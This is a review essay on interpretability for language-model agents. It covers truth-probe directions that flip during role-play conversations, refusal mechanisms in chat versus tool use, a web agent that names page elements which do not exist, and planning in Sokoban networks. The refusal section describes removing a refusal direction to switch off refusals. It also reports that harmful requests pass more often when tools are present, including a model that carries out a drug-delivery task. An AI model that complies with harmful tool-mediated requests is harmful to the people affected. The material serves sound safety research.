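Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, asked whether a direction in the activations keeps its meaning, rather than whether the same components operate. They mainly used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight model from Google.

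They began with yes/no questions about basic facts, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, balanced so that "yes" was right half the time. They gave the model each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer word. They then trained a probe (a regularised logistic regression) on 90% of the questions to predict whether the answer was true. The trained probe gives a direction in the activations along which true answers score high and false ones score low.

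Their first probe failed an easy test. When they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers, the direction reversed too, and false answers scored higher than true ones. The probe had apparently learned something closer to which answer the model was expected to give than to which answer was true. The researchers therefore trained a new probe on questions both with and without the opposite-day instructions, so that it had to find a direction that marked true answers in both cases.

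To follow this direction through a conversation, they used a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the true and false answers, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

with the sum taken over all the questions in a set. If the probe gives "No" a score of 4 on the question about sound and "Yes" a score of −3, that question adds 7. If the two scores trade places, it subtracts 7. A negative margin means that the probe gets the set backwards overall.

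They then placed two entire conversations in the model's context. In one, taken from earlier research, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. After each turn, they tested the generic questions and questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

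The margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same in both conversations, but the margin for questions on the topic became negative. The model's answers changed along with the margins. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy fell from 78% to 0% on chakra questions, but only from 99% to 95% on generic facts. The margin for on-topic questions reversed in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality.

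Gemma had not written either conversation, so the reversal might have been a reaction to unfamiliar text. The researchers checked this by holding the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as they could, and got a similar result. This matters for agents because it suggests that findings from replayed transcripts can carry over to text the model writes itself.

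Science fiction stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. A story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed them, even though the researchers had asked for ten pages. A story about a language model that becomes conscious changed them somewhat more. A lot of text about a false claim is evidently not enough to reverse the direction. It seems to matter more whether the model has been speaking as someone who believes the claim.

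For the steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues used a different direction, taken from just before the model answers. When the context was otherwise empty, steering with this direction pushed the model towards "yes". After the chakra conversation, the same intervention pushed the model towards "no", but after the consciousness conversation it still worked roughly as intended. A researcher who had checked only one of these contexts could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

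The effect may depend on the model. It was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and mostly absent in the 4-billion-parameter one. In Qwen3 14B, the researchers reproduced the opposite-day reversal but could not run the other tests, because the model did not answer the questions reliably even without a conversation. They tried only a handful of conversations, chosen for being dramatic, and the effect might not appear in an agent that spends fifty steps fixing software.

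### What the probe was measuring

The reversal has two possible explanations. The direction may have represented factuality at the start of the conversation and something else later. Or it may never have represented factuality, and the probe found something that usually correlates with it, such as whether a statement is true according to the character the model is playing.

The opposite day example shows how easy the second mistake is to make, since the researchers made a version of it with their first probe. Their improved probe rules out the possibility that the direction simply marks the answer the model is about to give. It does not rule out the possibility that the direction reflects the character's point of view, because somebody who plays opposite day still believes that the earth is smaller than the sun.

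The strongest evidence for this second reading comes from a scripted argument in which two copies of a language model debate whether they are conscious. The direction flipped depending on whose turn it was. The character's opinion changes with every message, but the model's knowledge presumably doesn't. This reading also explains why the results for generic questions held up, since a chatbot that believes it is a god can still believe that sound needs a medium. When the researchers added a turn to the chakra conversation in which the model criticised its earlier answers, the margin moved much of the way back. Lampinen and colleagues favour a role-play explanation, though they have not identified the mechanism behind the changes.

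The evidence isn't conclusive. The probe reads the activations after an answer is in place, so the experiments don't show that the direction causes anything. Asking a question may also change which role the model adopts.

On either reading, labelling the direction "true" on short prompts and keeping that label for the rest of the run would lead researchers to predict that an agent distrusts a claim it is acting on. The fix depends on which reading is right. If the meaning really drifts, researchers need to re-examine the direction in every new kind of context, and the explanation grows with the run. If the direction always marked what the current character believes, one corrected label could cover the whole conversation, provided that researchers can also tell which character the model is playing at each step.

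## How refusal changes between chat, tool use and long tasks

Refusal is a good test of whether a mechanism found in short prompts also explains how agents behave. Researchers have studied refusal in many models, the standard account of it is unusually simple, and they can present the same harmful request as a question or as a task to do with tools. If this account doesn't hold for agents, it is hard to be optimistic about more complicated ones.

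### The refusal direction in chat models

The account dates from 2024. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction, at the tokens that separate it from the model's reply. For each layer and position, they subtracted one average from the other:

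r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

This gave many candidate directions. The researchers kept the one that best switched refusal off and on in a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

They then removed this direction from every layer and token position:

x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions, but refused far fewer after the removal. Adding r at a single layer had the opposite effect and made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

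So the direction has a large causal effect on refusal in chat, but the experiments don't establish that it is the only such direction, or what it represents. Later work has complicated both points. *Minionese* (2026) describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that many directions can each control refusal, and that together they form multi-dimensional cones.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as declining to help with a crime or pointing out that a question is incomplete. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering along any of them raised refusal of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mostly affected the style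 of the refusal. However, removing the safety direction left a good deal of refusal in place for incomplete or impossible requests, which suggests that steering alone can hide the separate parts of a mechanism.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished a model's judgement that a request is harmful from its refusal to comply. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction from the last token before the reply. To tell the two directions apart, they asked after each request whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise.

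When a model is asked whether a harmless request is harmful, such as how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No". Steering Qwen2 along the harmfulness direction changed its answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions represent different things, since otherwise they should have pushed the answer the same way.

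An account of refusal therefore needs at least two parts: how the model detects harm, and how detecting it leads the model to refuse. Either part could change when the model is used as an agent.

### The same requests with tools

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, a KU Leuven study from September 2026, examined both parts in eight open models. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and presented each request in five ways:

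- Chat: the model has no tools and must answer in prose.
- Agent prompt: the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that should use tools, but the model has none.
- Tools visible, softer prompt: the model has the relevant tools, but the request asks for prose and the system prompt doesn't tell it to issue tool calls.
- Tools visible, standard prompt: the request still asks for prose, but the system prompt tells the model to use its tools where it can.
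- Tool use: the model has the tools and the standard prompt, and the request tells it to act through them.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools visible, softer prompt | Tools visible, standard prompt | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
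| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

The refusal rate fell in every model between chat and tool use, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Under the standard prompt, 35% to 88% of the total drop appeared as soon as the tools were visible, even though the request still asked for prose. That prompt also told the model to use its tools, which may have caused some of this early drop, but 23% to 62% of the total drop still appeared at this step under the softer prompt.

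Refusal rates in chat were a poor guide to which models would still refuse when given tools. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B both refused about 94% of requests in chat, but with tools one refused 10% and the other 78%. When a user asked Qwen3-32B to book a hotel and tell clients where to collect drugs, it refused in chat. With tools, it found a hotel, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed all three.

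A language model judged refusals in the two conditions without tools, while software checked for harmful tool calls in the other three. Rodríguez and colleagues accept that this difference in method may account for part of the gap between the conditions with and without tools. It can't explain the further drop in refusal between visible tools and tool use, since both conditions used the same check. The overall pattern also appeared in 250 scenarios about disclosing private information, where refusal fell significantly in seven of the eight models.

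### The model still registers harm

One possible explanation is that a model with tools no longer detects that a request is harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction for chat and another for tool use, using the activations just before the model's first reply. They then checked how well each direction separated harmful requests from harmless ones in the other setting.

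The chat direction and the tool direction each carry information about harm in the other setting. When the model had tools, a random harmful request had a higher reading on the chat direction than a random harmless one 76% to 91% of the time. For the tool direction on chat prompts, the figure was 73% to 94%.

The two directions are nonetheless quite different, with cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71. Estimates from separate halves of the data within one setting had similarities of 0.94 to 0.99, so noise can't explain the difference. Two directions can differ this much and both work because harmful and harmless requests differ along many dimensions, and each direction captures some of that difference.

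Rodríguez and colleagues found that their harm and refusal directions were closely aligned, and they took their readings at the last position before the reply, where Zhao and colleagues found mainly a refusal signal. The "harm" reading may therefore contain a good deal of refusal. But Llama-3.1-8B refused only 10% of harmful requests with tools, and the chat direction still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 81% of the time, so it must be picking up more than the final decision.

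The researchers also asked whether the same components produce the reading in both settings. They measured how much each neuron in four late MLP layers contributed to it, then selected those that contributed relatively more in chat or relatively more with tools. They replaced these neurons' activations with their average on harmless requests and tested the effect on requests they had not used to select the neurons.

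In seven of the eight models, disabling a setting's own neurons lowered the harm reading in that setting more than disabling the other setting's neurons or a matched random set. This held in both settings for every test that disabled at least 800 neurons. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its MLP components.

Results for attention heads were less consistent. In 8 of 28 comparisons across those seven models, the heads selected for the other setting had the larger effect. This might mean that the two settings share many heads, but other heads can also partly compensate for disabled ones.

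These experiments measured the harm reading but not whether the model then refused. They show that the reading depends partly on different neurons in the two settings, but they don't show that this difference causes the drop in refusal.

### A higher threshold for refusing

Comparing requests with the same harm reading gives more direct evidence. In chat, models refused at similar rates whatever the reading. With tools, they mostly complied below a certain reading and mostly refused above it. Among the third of harmful requests with the lowest readings, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than in chat.

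Rodríguez and colleagues define the threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. When the models had tools, the threshold fell within the range of readings for harmful requests in all eight models. In chat, it fell below that entire range in five of them, which is why those five refused almost all the harmful requests.

Tool prompts also tended to have lower readings than chat prompts, but the shift along the harm direction was no larger than along a typical random direction. If anything, such a general shift would hide part of the change in threshold, because it makes requests look less harmful than in chat.

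The model appears to detect harm in both chat and tool use, but to need a stronger harm signal before it refuses when using tools. This describes how refusal varies with the strength of the signal, but doesn't identify what inside the model sets the threshold, which a circuit account of the agent would need to do.

### Testing the chat direction on tool calls

*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) took a refusal direction computed from chat prompts and applied it to tool calls in five open models. When given tools, each model made unsafe calls on between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. Activation along the refusal direction was lower with tools than in chat in four of the five models. In all five, lower activation predicted unsafe calls, with 76% to 86% accuracy on the same pairwise measure.

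They then used activation patching to restore the activation along this direction to its value in chat. This prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and less than half in most models. When it worked, the model usually made no tool call rather than a safer one. The chat direction is therefore a fairly good warning sign but only a partial explanation of the agent's behaviour.

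Gupta and colleagues also failed to reproduce some of Arditi and colleagues' 2024 results in chat. Removing the refusal direction lowered refusal in three models but raised it in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. I suspect the choice of direction is partly responsible. Gupta and colleagues used the layer where the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts were furthest apart, whereas Arditi and colleagues chose a direction for its effect on refusal. A better direction might explain more of the tool calls too.

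Refusal is also less clear-cut when the model has tools. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) gave seven open models a web-retrieval tool and found that the models also wrote a refusal in 33.6% of the cases where they called it on a harmful request. Mistral-7B, by contrast, called the tool on only 8% of harmful requests but gave a harmful answer to 67%, mostly from memory. Steering the models along the text-refusal direction as they decided whether to call the tool changed the call rate in four models, but the rate did not always move the same way.

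The explanation of refusal in chat fails the fit condition because it predicts whether the model will refuse in words, while the agent's next context depends on whether a tool ran and what it returned.

### From one turn to many

The results are more encouraging for composition when the model already has tools. Rodríguez and colleagues compared refusal after a single exchange with refusal in full AgentHarm tasks, where the model acts over several turns. The rates differed by an average of 6.3 percentage points. Four of the eight models refused more often in the multi-turn tasks, and the other four refused less often.

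The appendix reports that the two tests also agreed well on individual requests, which similar averages alone would not show. The correlation between a request's refusal rates in the two tests was 0.82, and in 88.5% of cases the tests agreed on whether the model refused. With these overall refusal rates, unrelated results would agree only about half the time.

Llama-3.1-8B was the outlier. It refused 7.5% of requests in a single exchange but 31.6% over many turns, and its correlation was only 0.49. Without this model, the average difference falls to 3.8 points.

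The two tests also used different prompt formats and sets of tools, so Rodríguez and colleagues treat the comparison as indicative rather than as a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests that an account of the first decision with tools can predict much about how a short run ends. The larger change comes between chat and tool use, before the agent has taken any steps.

### Long contexts and late refusals

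AgentHarm tasks are short compared with many agent runs. In *When Refusals Fail* (December 2025), Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues lengthened them by adding up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They tested GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok 4 Fast on the easiest versions of the tasks, which include detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to call first.

Adding random tokens after the task description changed models' refusal rates in different directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks at first and about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but halved according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it neared its maximum context length.

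These shifts don't necessarily reflect a change in how the models handle harmful requests. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks also fell by half, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero, so both were failing at ordinary work too. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. They reached the models through commercial services, so they couldn't examine activations or rule out the providers' own safety filters. Random tokens are also a poor substitute for an agent's real history, especially since the conversation experiments with Gemma suggest that what a context contains can matter more than its length.

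Their distinction between immediate and delayed refusals is more useful for explaining agents. An immediate refusal comes straight after the task description, and a delayed one comes after at least one tool call. Only a small percentage of refusals were delayed, but the share rose with context length, especially for Grok 4 Fast. The researchers suggest that a model may carry out a harmless-looking part of a task, such as a search, and refuse only when it reaches the harmful action.

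A refusal rate for whole runs doesn't show this difference. If Qwen3-32B had emailed two of the three drug clients and then refused to email the third, the multi-turn test would count the run as a refusal. An explanation of the agent has to predict both whether and when the agent refuses.

### What a chat account predicts about an agent

An account of refusal based on chat can help predict which requests an agent will recognise as harmful and, less reliably, which will lead to unsafe tool calls. But it badly overestimates how often the agent will refuse. It is also little help in predicting whether the agent will refuse in words but make the call anyway, or stop only after some of the harm is done.

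If each model has one refusal threshold for chat and another for tool use, and the second holds throughout a run, researchers might need only a single correction that doesn't grow with the number of steps. The agreement between single-turn and multi-turn refusal gives this some support. But researchers would have to measure the correction for each model, because they can't infer its size from chat behaviour, and very long contexts might require another.

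Delayed refusals would be a good test of whether the harm reading rises past a fixed threshold as the agent approaches the harmful action, or the threshold itself moves during the run. Rodríguez and colleagues took their readings before the first reply, and Hadeliya and colleagues had no access to activations, so neither study can show which happens. Researchers would need to take the reading at every turn of runs in which the agent begins a harmful task and then stops.

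## A web agent that names page elements which do not exist

Researchers who study refusal in agents can start from a direction already known from chat models. Most agent failures offer no such starting point. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, a position paper of May 2026, argue that current tools cannot yet explain failures that develop over a whole run. The same four researchers later used most of the same experiments to make a narrower argument in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*

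### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

The position paper divides agent failures into two kinds. In a surface-level failure, the agent writes out an action incorrectly. For example, an agent looking for attractions in Hong Kong picks the right link but leaves out a closing bracket in the code that identifies it. The error is visible in the output, and researchers have already traced several such errors to mechanisms inside a model.

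In a trajectory-level failure, the actions are well formed but the agent has decided to do the wrong thing. For example, an agent asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics on espn.com searches Google, clicks on his name and ends up on Wikipedia. The category also includes problems that build up over many steps, such as gradual drift away from the goal. Aghzal and colleagues accept that some failures fall between the two kinds.

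They argue that trajectory-level failures violate three assumptions behind most successful circuit research:

- Localizability: a few components and positions within one step account for the behaviour. In "The keys to the cabinet", researchers can change "keys" to "key" and know which word should affect the verb. A web agent's decision may depend on its task, the page and its earlier actions, with no obvious word to change.
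- Stationarity: researchers can compare the model's computation against a fixed baseline. An agent's context and environment change after every action, so no two steps share one. The agent may also make a wrong choice and carry out several more steps normally before the failure appears, in which case researchers may study the wrong step.
- A closed system: the causes of the outcome lie inside the model. An agent might visit a website before and after an update, with identical internal computations but different results.

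The last of these matters less if an explanation of the agent is allowed to take the environment's responses as given. The stationarity argument also seems too strong. Activation patching can compare two versions of the same step, so step 5 doesn't have to resemble step 12. But it does require a second version of step 5 that differs in one controlled respect, which may be hard to get from a live website.

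### Invented search boxes

The case study used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, on tasks from the Online-Mind2Web benchmark. The agent could interact with live web pages at most ten times per task. Its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three of its previous steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write a sentence of reasoning and then choose an action from the list.

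If the model wrote an action that was not on the list, the researchers counted it as hallucinated. This happened in 32.6% of the 2,071 actions from 300 runs. In one run, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on CarMax, a used-car site. It tried to type "Tesla Model 3" into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", but the list contained no such box. It could have clicked the "Shop" link instead.

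Aghzal and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts activations at intermediate layers directly into predictions of the next word. When the agent hallucinated, the predictions from later layers settled on generic words such as "Search", "Find" and "Explore". When it chose a valid action, they settled on words that matched the page. On their project page, the researchers call this early commitment to a generic intention "a hallmark of a trajectory-level failure".

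That reading is plausible, but the logit lens examines one forward pass, so it can't show that the intention formed at an earlier step. The definition of hallucination also seems to cover simple copying errors. A link with a missing bracket, which the position paper uses as its example of a surface-level failure, would not match the list either. The researchers say that invented elements such as search boxes are the most common pattern, but they don't say what share of the errors these elements make up.

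### Looking for the responsible components

The researchers first looked for individual components that cause the hallucinations. Starting from valid actions, they amplified the output of each MLP layer tenfold or added noise to each attention head, at the point where the model begins to write the element's name. Changing most components had little effect. When a change did produce an invalid action, it was often gibberish, such as "VAR-1" followed by a long string of zeros, rather than a plausible search box.

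They then tried to repair hallucinations by changing several components at once. The best of more than 40 combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the MLPs in layers 22 to 24. It repaired 8.9% of hallucinated actions and made 2.4% of valid ones invalid. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* concludes that the computation is distributed over many components.

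They also tested which part of the input mattered. In cases where the model wrote "Search", they replaced one part of the input with noise and measured the probability of that word. It was 0.33 with noise in the action list and 0.67 with noise in the task description. The list clearly matters, but this doesn't show which of its properties leads the model to write "Search". In the Dallas experiment, by contrast, researchers could replace Texas with California and predict the new answer.

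Restoring the original residual stream at the last layer raised the probability by 0.36, while restoring the output of attention or an MLP at a single layer raised it by less than 0.08. The researchers take this as further evidence that the information is distributed. But the last layer's residual stream contains almost everything the model needs for its prediction. If they restored it at the position where the model predicts the word, as seems likely, the model would have predicted the word again regardless of where the computation took place.

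### A direction that repairs most of the errors

Searching for a direction in the activations worked much better. The researchers trained probes to predict whether the next action would be hallucinated. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, the best probe scored a random hallucinated action higher than a random valid one 80% of the time (an AUC of 0.80).

They conclude that the model has already committed to a hallucinated action by this point. The probe might instead detect that a mistake is likely, for example because the task calls for a search and the page has no search box. Steering is a better test of whether the direction affects the action.

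The researchers turned the probes' weights into steering vectors and tried them at several positions, layers and strengths. The best vector acted at layer 17, just before the model wrote the code that identifies the page element. They also tested this vector after changing the action list from JSON to a numbered list. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions that steering fixed and the percentage of valid actions that it broke.

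| Steering strength | Original format: repaired | Original format: spoiled | Numbered list: repaired | Numbered list: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9 | 0.0 | 19.4 | 0.0 |
| 20 | 75.6 | 3.1 | 41.9 | 2.3 |
| 40 | 85.4 | 7.0 | 58.1 | 7.0 |
| 60 | 48.8 | 30.2 | not reported | not reported |
| 80 | 0.0 | 96.9 | not reported | not reported |

If these rates held across the whole dataset, steering at strength 40 would reduce the share of hallucinated actions from 32.6% to about 9.5%, while the best component intervention would reduce it only to about 31.3%. The project page nevertheless calls the intervention that repaired 8.9% of cases the best one the researchers found.

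The test was small. All the repair rates in the original format are multiples of 1/41, so there were probably 41 hallucinated actions, of which steering repaired 35. The 95% confidence interval for the true repair rate is about 72% to 93%. The researchers tried 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, and picking the best one may have inflated the repair rate a little. But the vector from layer 18 did almost as well, so the effect is unlikely to be a fluke.

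The steering result suggests that the failure has a more compact cause than the component search found. Many attention heads and MLPs may each contribute a little to one direction, so changing that direction would have much more effect than changing a few of them. The comparison is slightly unfair because the component interventions acted at a later token, where steering was also less effective. Even there, steering repaired 46% of the errors, although it spoiled 10% of valid actions.

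Steering doesn't explain what normally sets the direction's value. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know which components or input properties drive the effect. Strong steering can also change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. To turn the result into a circuit explanation, researchers would have to trace which components write to the direction and what in the prompt those components respond to.

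It is also unclear what the direction represents. An action counts as repaired if it appears on the list, whether or not it helps with the task. If the direction only makes the model more likely to copy from the list, steering might replace an invented search box with a real but useless link.

The researchers also looked for relevant features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The features that best distinguished hallucinated actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words. However, the researchers examined only layer 27, and steering had worked best at layers 17 and 18, so they may have missed relevant features in those earlier layers.

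### A change of format

When the researchers changed the format of the list, the best repair rate fell from 85% to 58%. The direction kept about two-thirds of its effect, but that effect depends partly on how the prompt presents the actions. With the new format, the repair rate was still rising at the highest steering strength reported, so stronger steering might recover some of the loss. This test was even smaller, apparently covering 31 hallucinated actions.

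This is a problem when applying an explanation of one agent to another. It is less of a problem when chaining explanations within a run, because the software that runs an agent usually presents its actions in the same format at every step. The case study doesn't report whether the direction works equally well at step 2 and step 9, which would be more useful for judging whether explanations of single steps add up.

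### Copying from earlier steps

The later paper adds an experiment that put noise in the action list at steps where the agent had chosen a valid action. In half of these steps, the agent had used the same element name before and could recover it from its action history. The noise changed the agent's choice only when the list was the agent's only source for the name.

The researchers present this as a difficulty for circuit discovery, since the input that matters varies from step to step. This variation makes averaging over steps risky, because a circuit that reads names from the list might look essential at one step and irrelevant at the next, even if the model has not changed.

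But the variation seems to follow a pattern. An account with two branches, one for copying a name from the history and one for reading it from the list, might cover both kinds of step without growing as the run gets longer. It would also explain how one step influences the next, because the agent can write a name at step 3 and copy it at step 4. Researchers would still have to identify the components behind each branch and determine what happens when both sources are available.

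### Matched pairs on live websites

To get matched pairs of valid and hallucinated actions for activation patching, Aghzal and colleagues removed from the list the action the agent had chosen at the first step, then ran the agent again. It hallucinated in only 38% of cases and chose a different valid action in the other 62%.

The original and modified runs then diverged. At the next step, they chose the same element in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between their pages (the number of words on both pages divided by the number on either) was 0.52. The researchers conclude that they can't meaningfully swap activations between the two runs after this point.

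Some of this divergence is unavoidable, since removing the agent's chosen action forces it to do something else. Two unmodified runs might also diverge on a live website, and comparing the modified runs with unmodified ones would show how much divergence the intervention added. The overlap between the pages rose to 0.63 and then 0.67 over the next two steps. This might mean that some runs returned to similar pages, though pages on the same website also share menus and other text.

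The first step is more promising than the researchers suggest. Its two prompts differ by a single entry in the list, and in 38% of cases one leads to a valid action and the other to a hallucination. Those pairs are close to what activation patching requires. Removing an entry shifts the position of everything after it, but researchers could instead replace the entry with another of the same length. The results might not generalise, because the pages on which the agent hallucinates after losing one entry may be unusual.

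Matched pairs of this kind could help explain the decision at the first step, but not its effect on the rest of the run, which researchers can measure only by rerunning the agent.

### Evidence about one step

The experiments don't show whether an earlier step caused the hallucinations. The researchers say that their probe result violates "temporal locality" because the model appears to commit to the action before writing it. But the end of the prompt and the invented search box belong to the same step, so the probe gives a warning only a few dozen tokens in advance, though this is still useful for monitoring.

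An earlier action could well be the cause. If an agent follows the wrong link at step 2, it may look at step 5 for a search box that exists only on the page it should have visited. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a related problem, downstream contamination, in which later steps can show stronger signs of failure because of an earlier mistake. A method that scores each step separately may therefore identify the wrong step as the source. The paper's method, SOAP, uses attention patterns to estimate which steps depend on which, then passes evidence of an error back to the step that likely caused it.

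Researchers could fairly easily test whether the web agent's earlier steps contribute to the hallucination by replacing the three previous steps in its prompt while keeping the page and the action list fixed. If the agent still hallucinates, the cause probably lies in how the model handles that page. If it doesn't, an explanation of the current step would have to include what the agent wrote before.

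The study also covers only one small model and one type of error. It cites *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) as evidence that even frontier models invent page elements when they have only a few basic actions to choose from, but larger models may not make the mistake for the same reason.

### From trajectories to a single failure

The position paper uses the hallucinations to illustrate trajectory-level failures and argues that such failures need new methods. The later paper reports the same probe, steering and counterfactual results, but drops the distinction between surface-level and trajectory-level failures, the closed-system assumption, and the argument that a failure may begin several steps before it appears. It concludes that existing tools can detect the agent's decision in advance and steer the agent away from the error, but can't explain how the model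 reaches that decision.

This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better. A study of errors within single steps can reveal gaps in existing tools, but it can't show that those tools fail on long trajectories. The later paper also omits useful material, including the position paper's section on limitations and its replies to objections. One objection was that existing causal methods might work on agents if researchers applied them more carefully. Aghzal and colleagues replied that these methods yield only partial insights and can become intractable when many components contribute to the same effect. The steering result weakens this reply, since a single direction had a large effect even though the components behind it were hard to find.

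### A chain of attribution

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* presents its experiments as one level of the broader proposal in *Understanding LLM Agents Requires a Chain of Attribution* (2026). In that paper, Aghzal, Geva, Hassan, Stein and Yao argue that explaining agents requires several levels of attribution that combine behavioural analysis with mechanistic interpretability.

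For the agent that ended up on Wikipedia, researchers might begin such a chain by rerunning the task from each step to find the decision that made failure likely. If this was the decision to search Google instead of going to espn.com, they could then look for the parts of the prompt that influenced it, and finally for the circuit that used those parts. Qian and colleagues already narrow an explanation from messages to sentences, but their method does not identify the circuit.

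This approach would avoid the need for a circuit explanation of every step, but it would work only if each level explained the same thing as the one before. For example, a circuit that explains why the agent typed "Cristiano Ronaldo" into Google would not explain why it used Google. The approach would also be harder to apply to an agent that drifts from its goal over fifty steps, because there may be no single decision for the circuit analysis to explain.

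## Planning mechanisms in game-playing networks and in language models

Researchers have had more success explaining long runs of behaviour in game-playing networks, where they can sometimes read a plan from the activations many moves ahead. One of these networks probably provides the best example so far of a mechanism that works step by step and explains behaviour over dozens of steps.

### A puzzle game and a network with memory

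In Sokoban, the player walks around a small grid of walls and floor and pushes boxes onto targets. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. This makes the game a popular test of planning.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network design called Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), which plays Sokoban well. Unlike a standard language model, a DRC has a hidden state that it repeatedly overwrites. The hidden state consists of channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. The network updates its channels by convolution. It computes the new number at each square from the numbers at that square and its neighbours, using the same weights, called a kernel, for every square.

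The version that researchers have studied most, DRC(3,3), has three layers of 32 channels each. It runs all three layers three times before every move, and researchers call each of these runs a tick. If h is the hidden state and x is the picture of the board, every tick computes

h ← U(h, x)

with the same function U. After the third tick, the network reads its next move (up, down, left or right) from the hidden state, which then carries over to the following move.

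The network learned by trial and error. It earned points for putting boxes on targets and finishing levels, and lost a tenth of a point for every move. Nobody gave it a planning algorithm or a program for simulating moves.

### Reading a plan fifty moves ahead

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a DRC(3,3) network with 1.29 million parameters and looked for a plan in its hidden state. For each square, they used a probe to predict whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction. Together, the predictions trace the boxes' routes across the board.

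On hard levels, the probe's F1 score, which penalises both missed moves and false alarms, was 86%. The probe identified at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to a training level takes 30 steps, so the plan can cover more steps than a typical game.

To test whether the network uses this plan, the researchers edited the hidden state so that the probe would read a different direction at one square. The agent followed the edited plan 49% of the time. Many of the failures seem to have been cases where the network avoided a move that would have trapped a box against a wall. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked.

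A probe for the agent's own route did much worse on these tests, at 7% and 21%, although it had predicted the route fairly well. The network seems to store its plan mainly as routes for boxes.

When the researchers stopped editing the network to impose a plan, it generally formed a better plan and followed that instead. The network keeps revising its plan as it plays, so an explanation that treats the plan as a fixed list of moves would give the wrong prediction here.

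Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, changed the plans of a separately trained DRC over entire levels. They used one probe to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square, and another to predict the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. Each probe's only input was the network's activations at that square. Both did far better than probes given the board, so they weren't simply computing the solution to the puzzle themselves.

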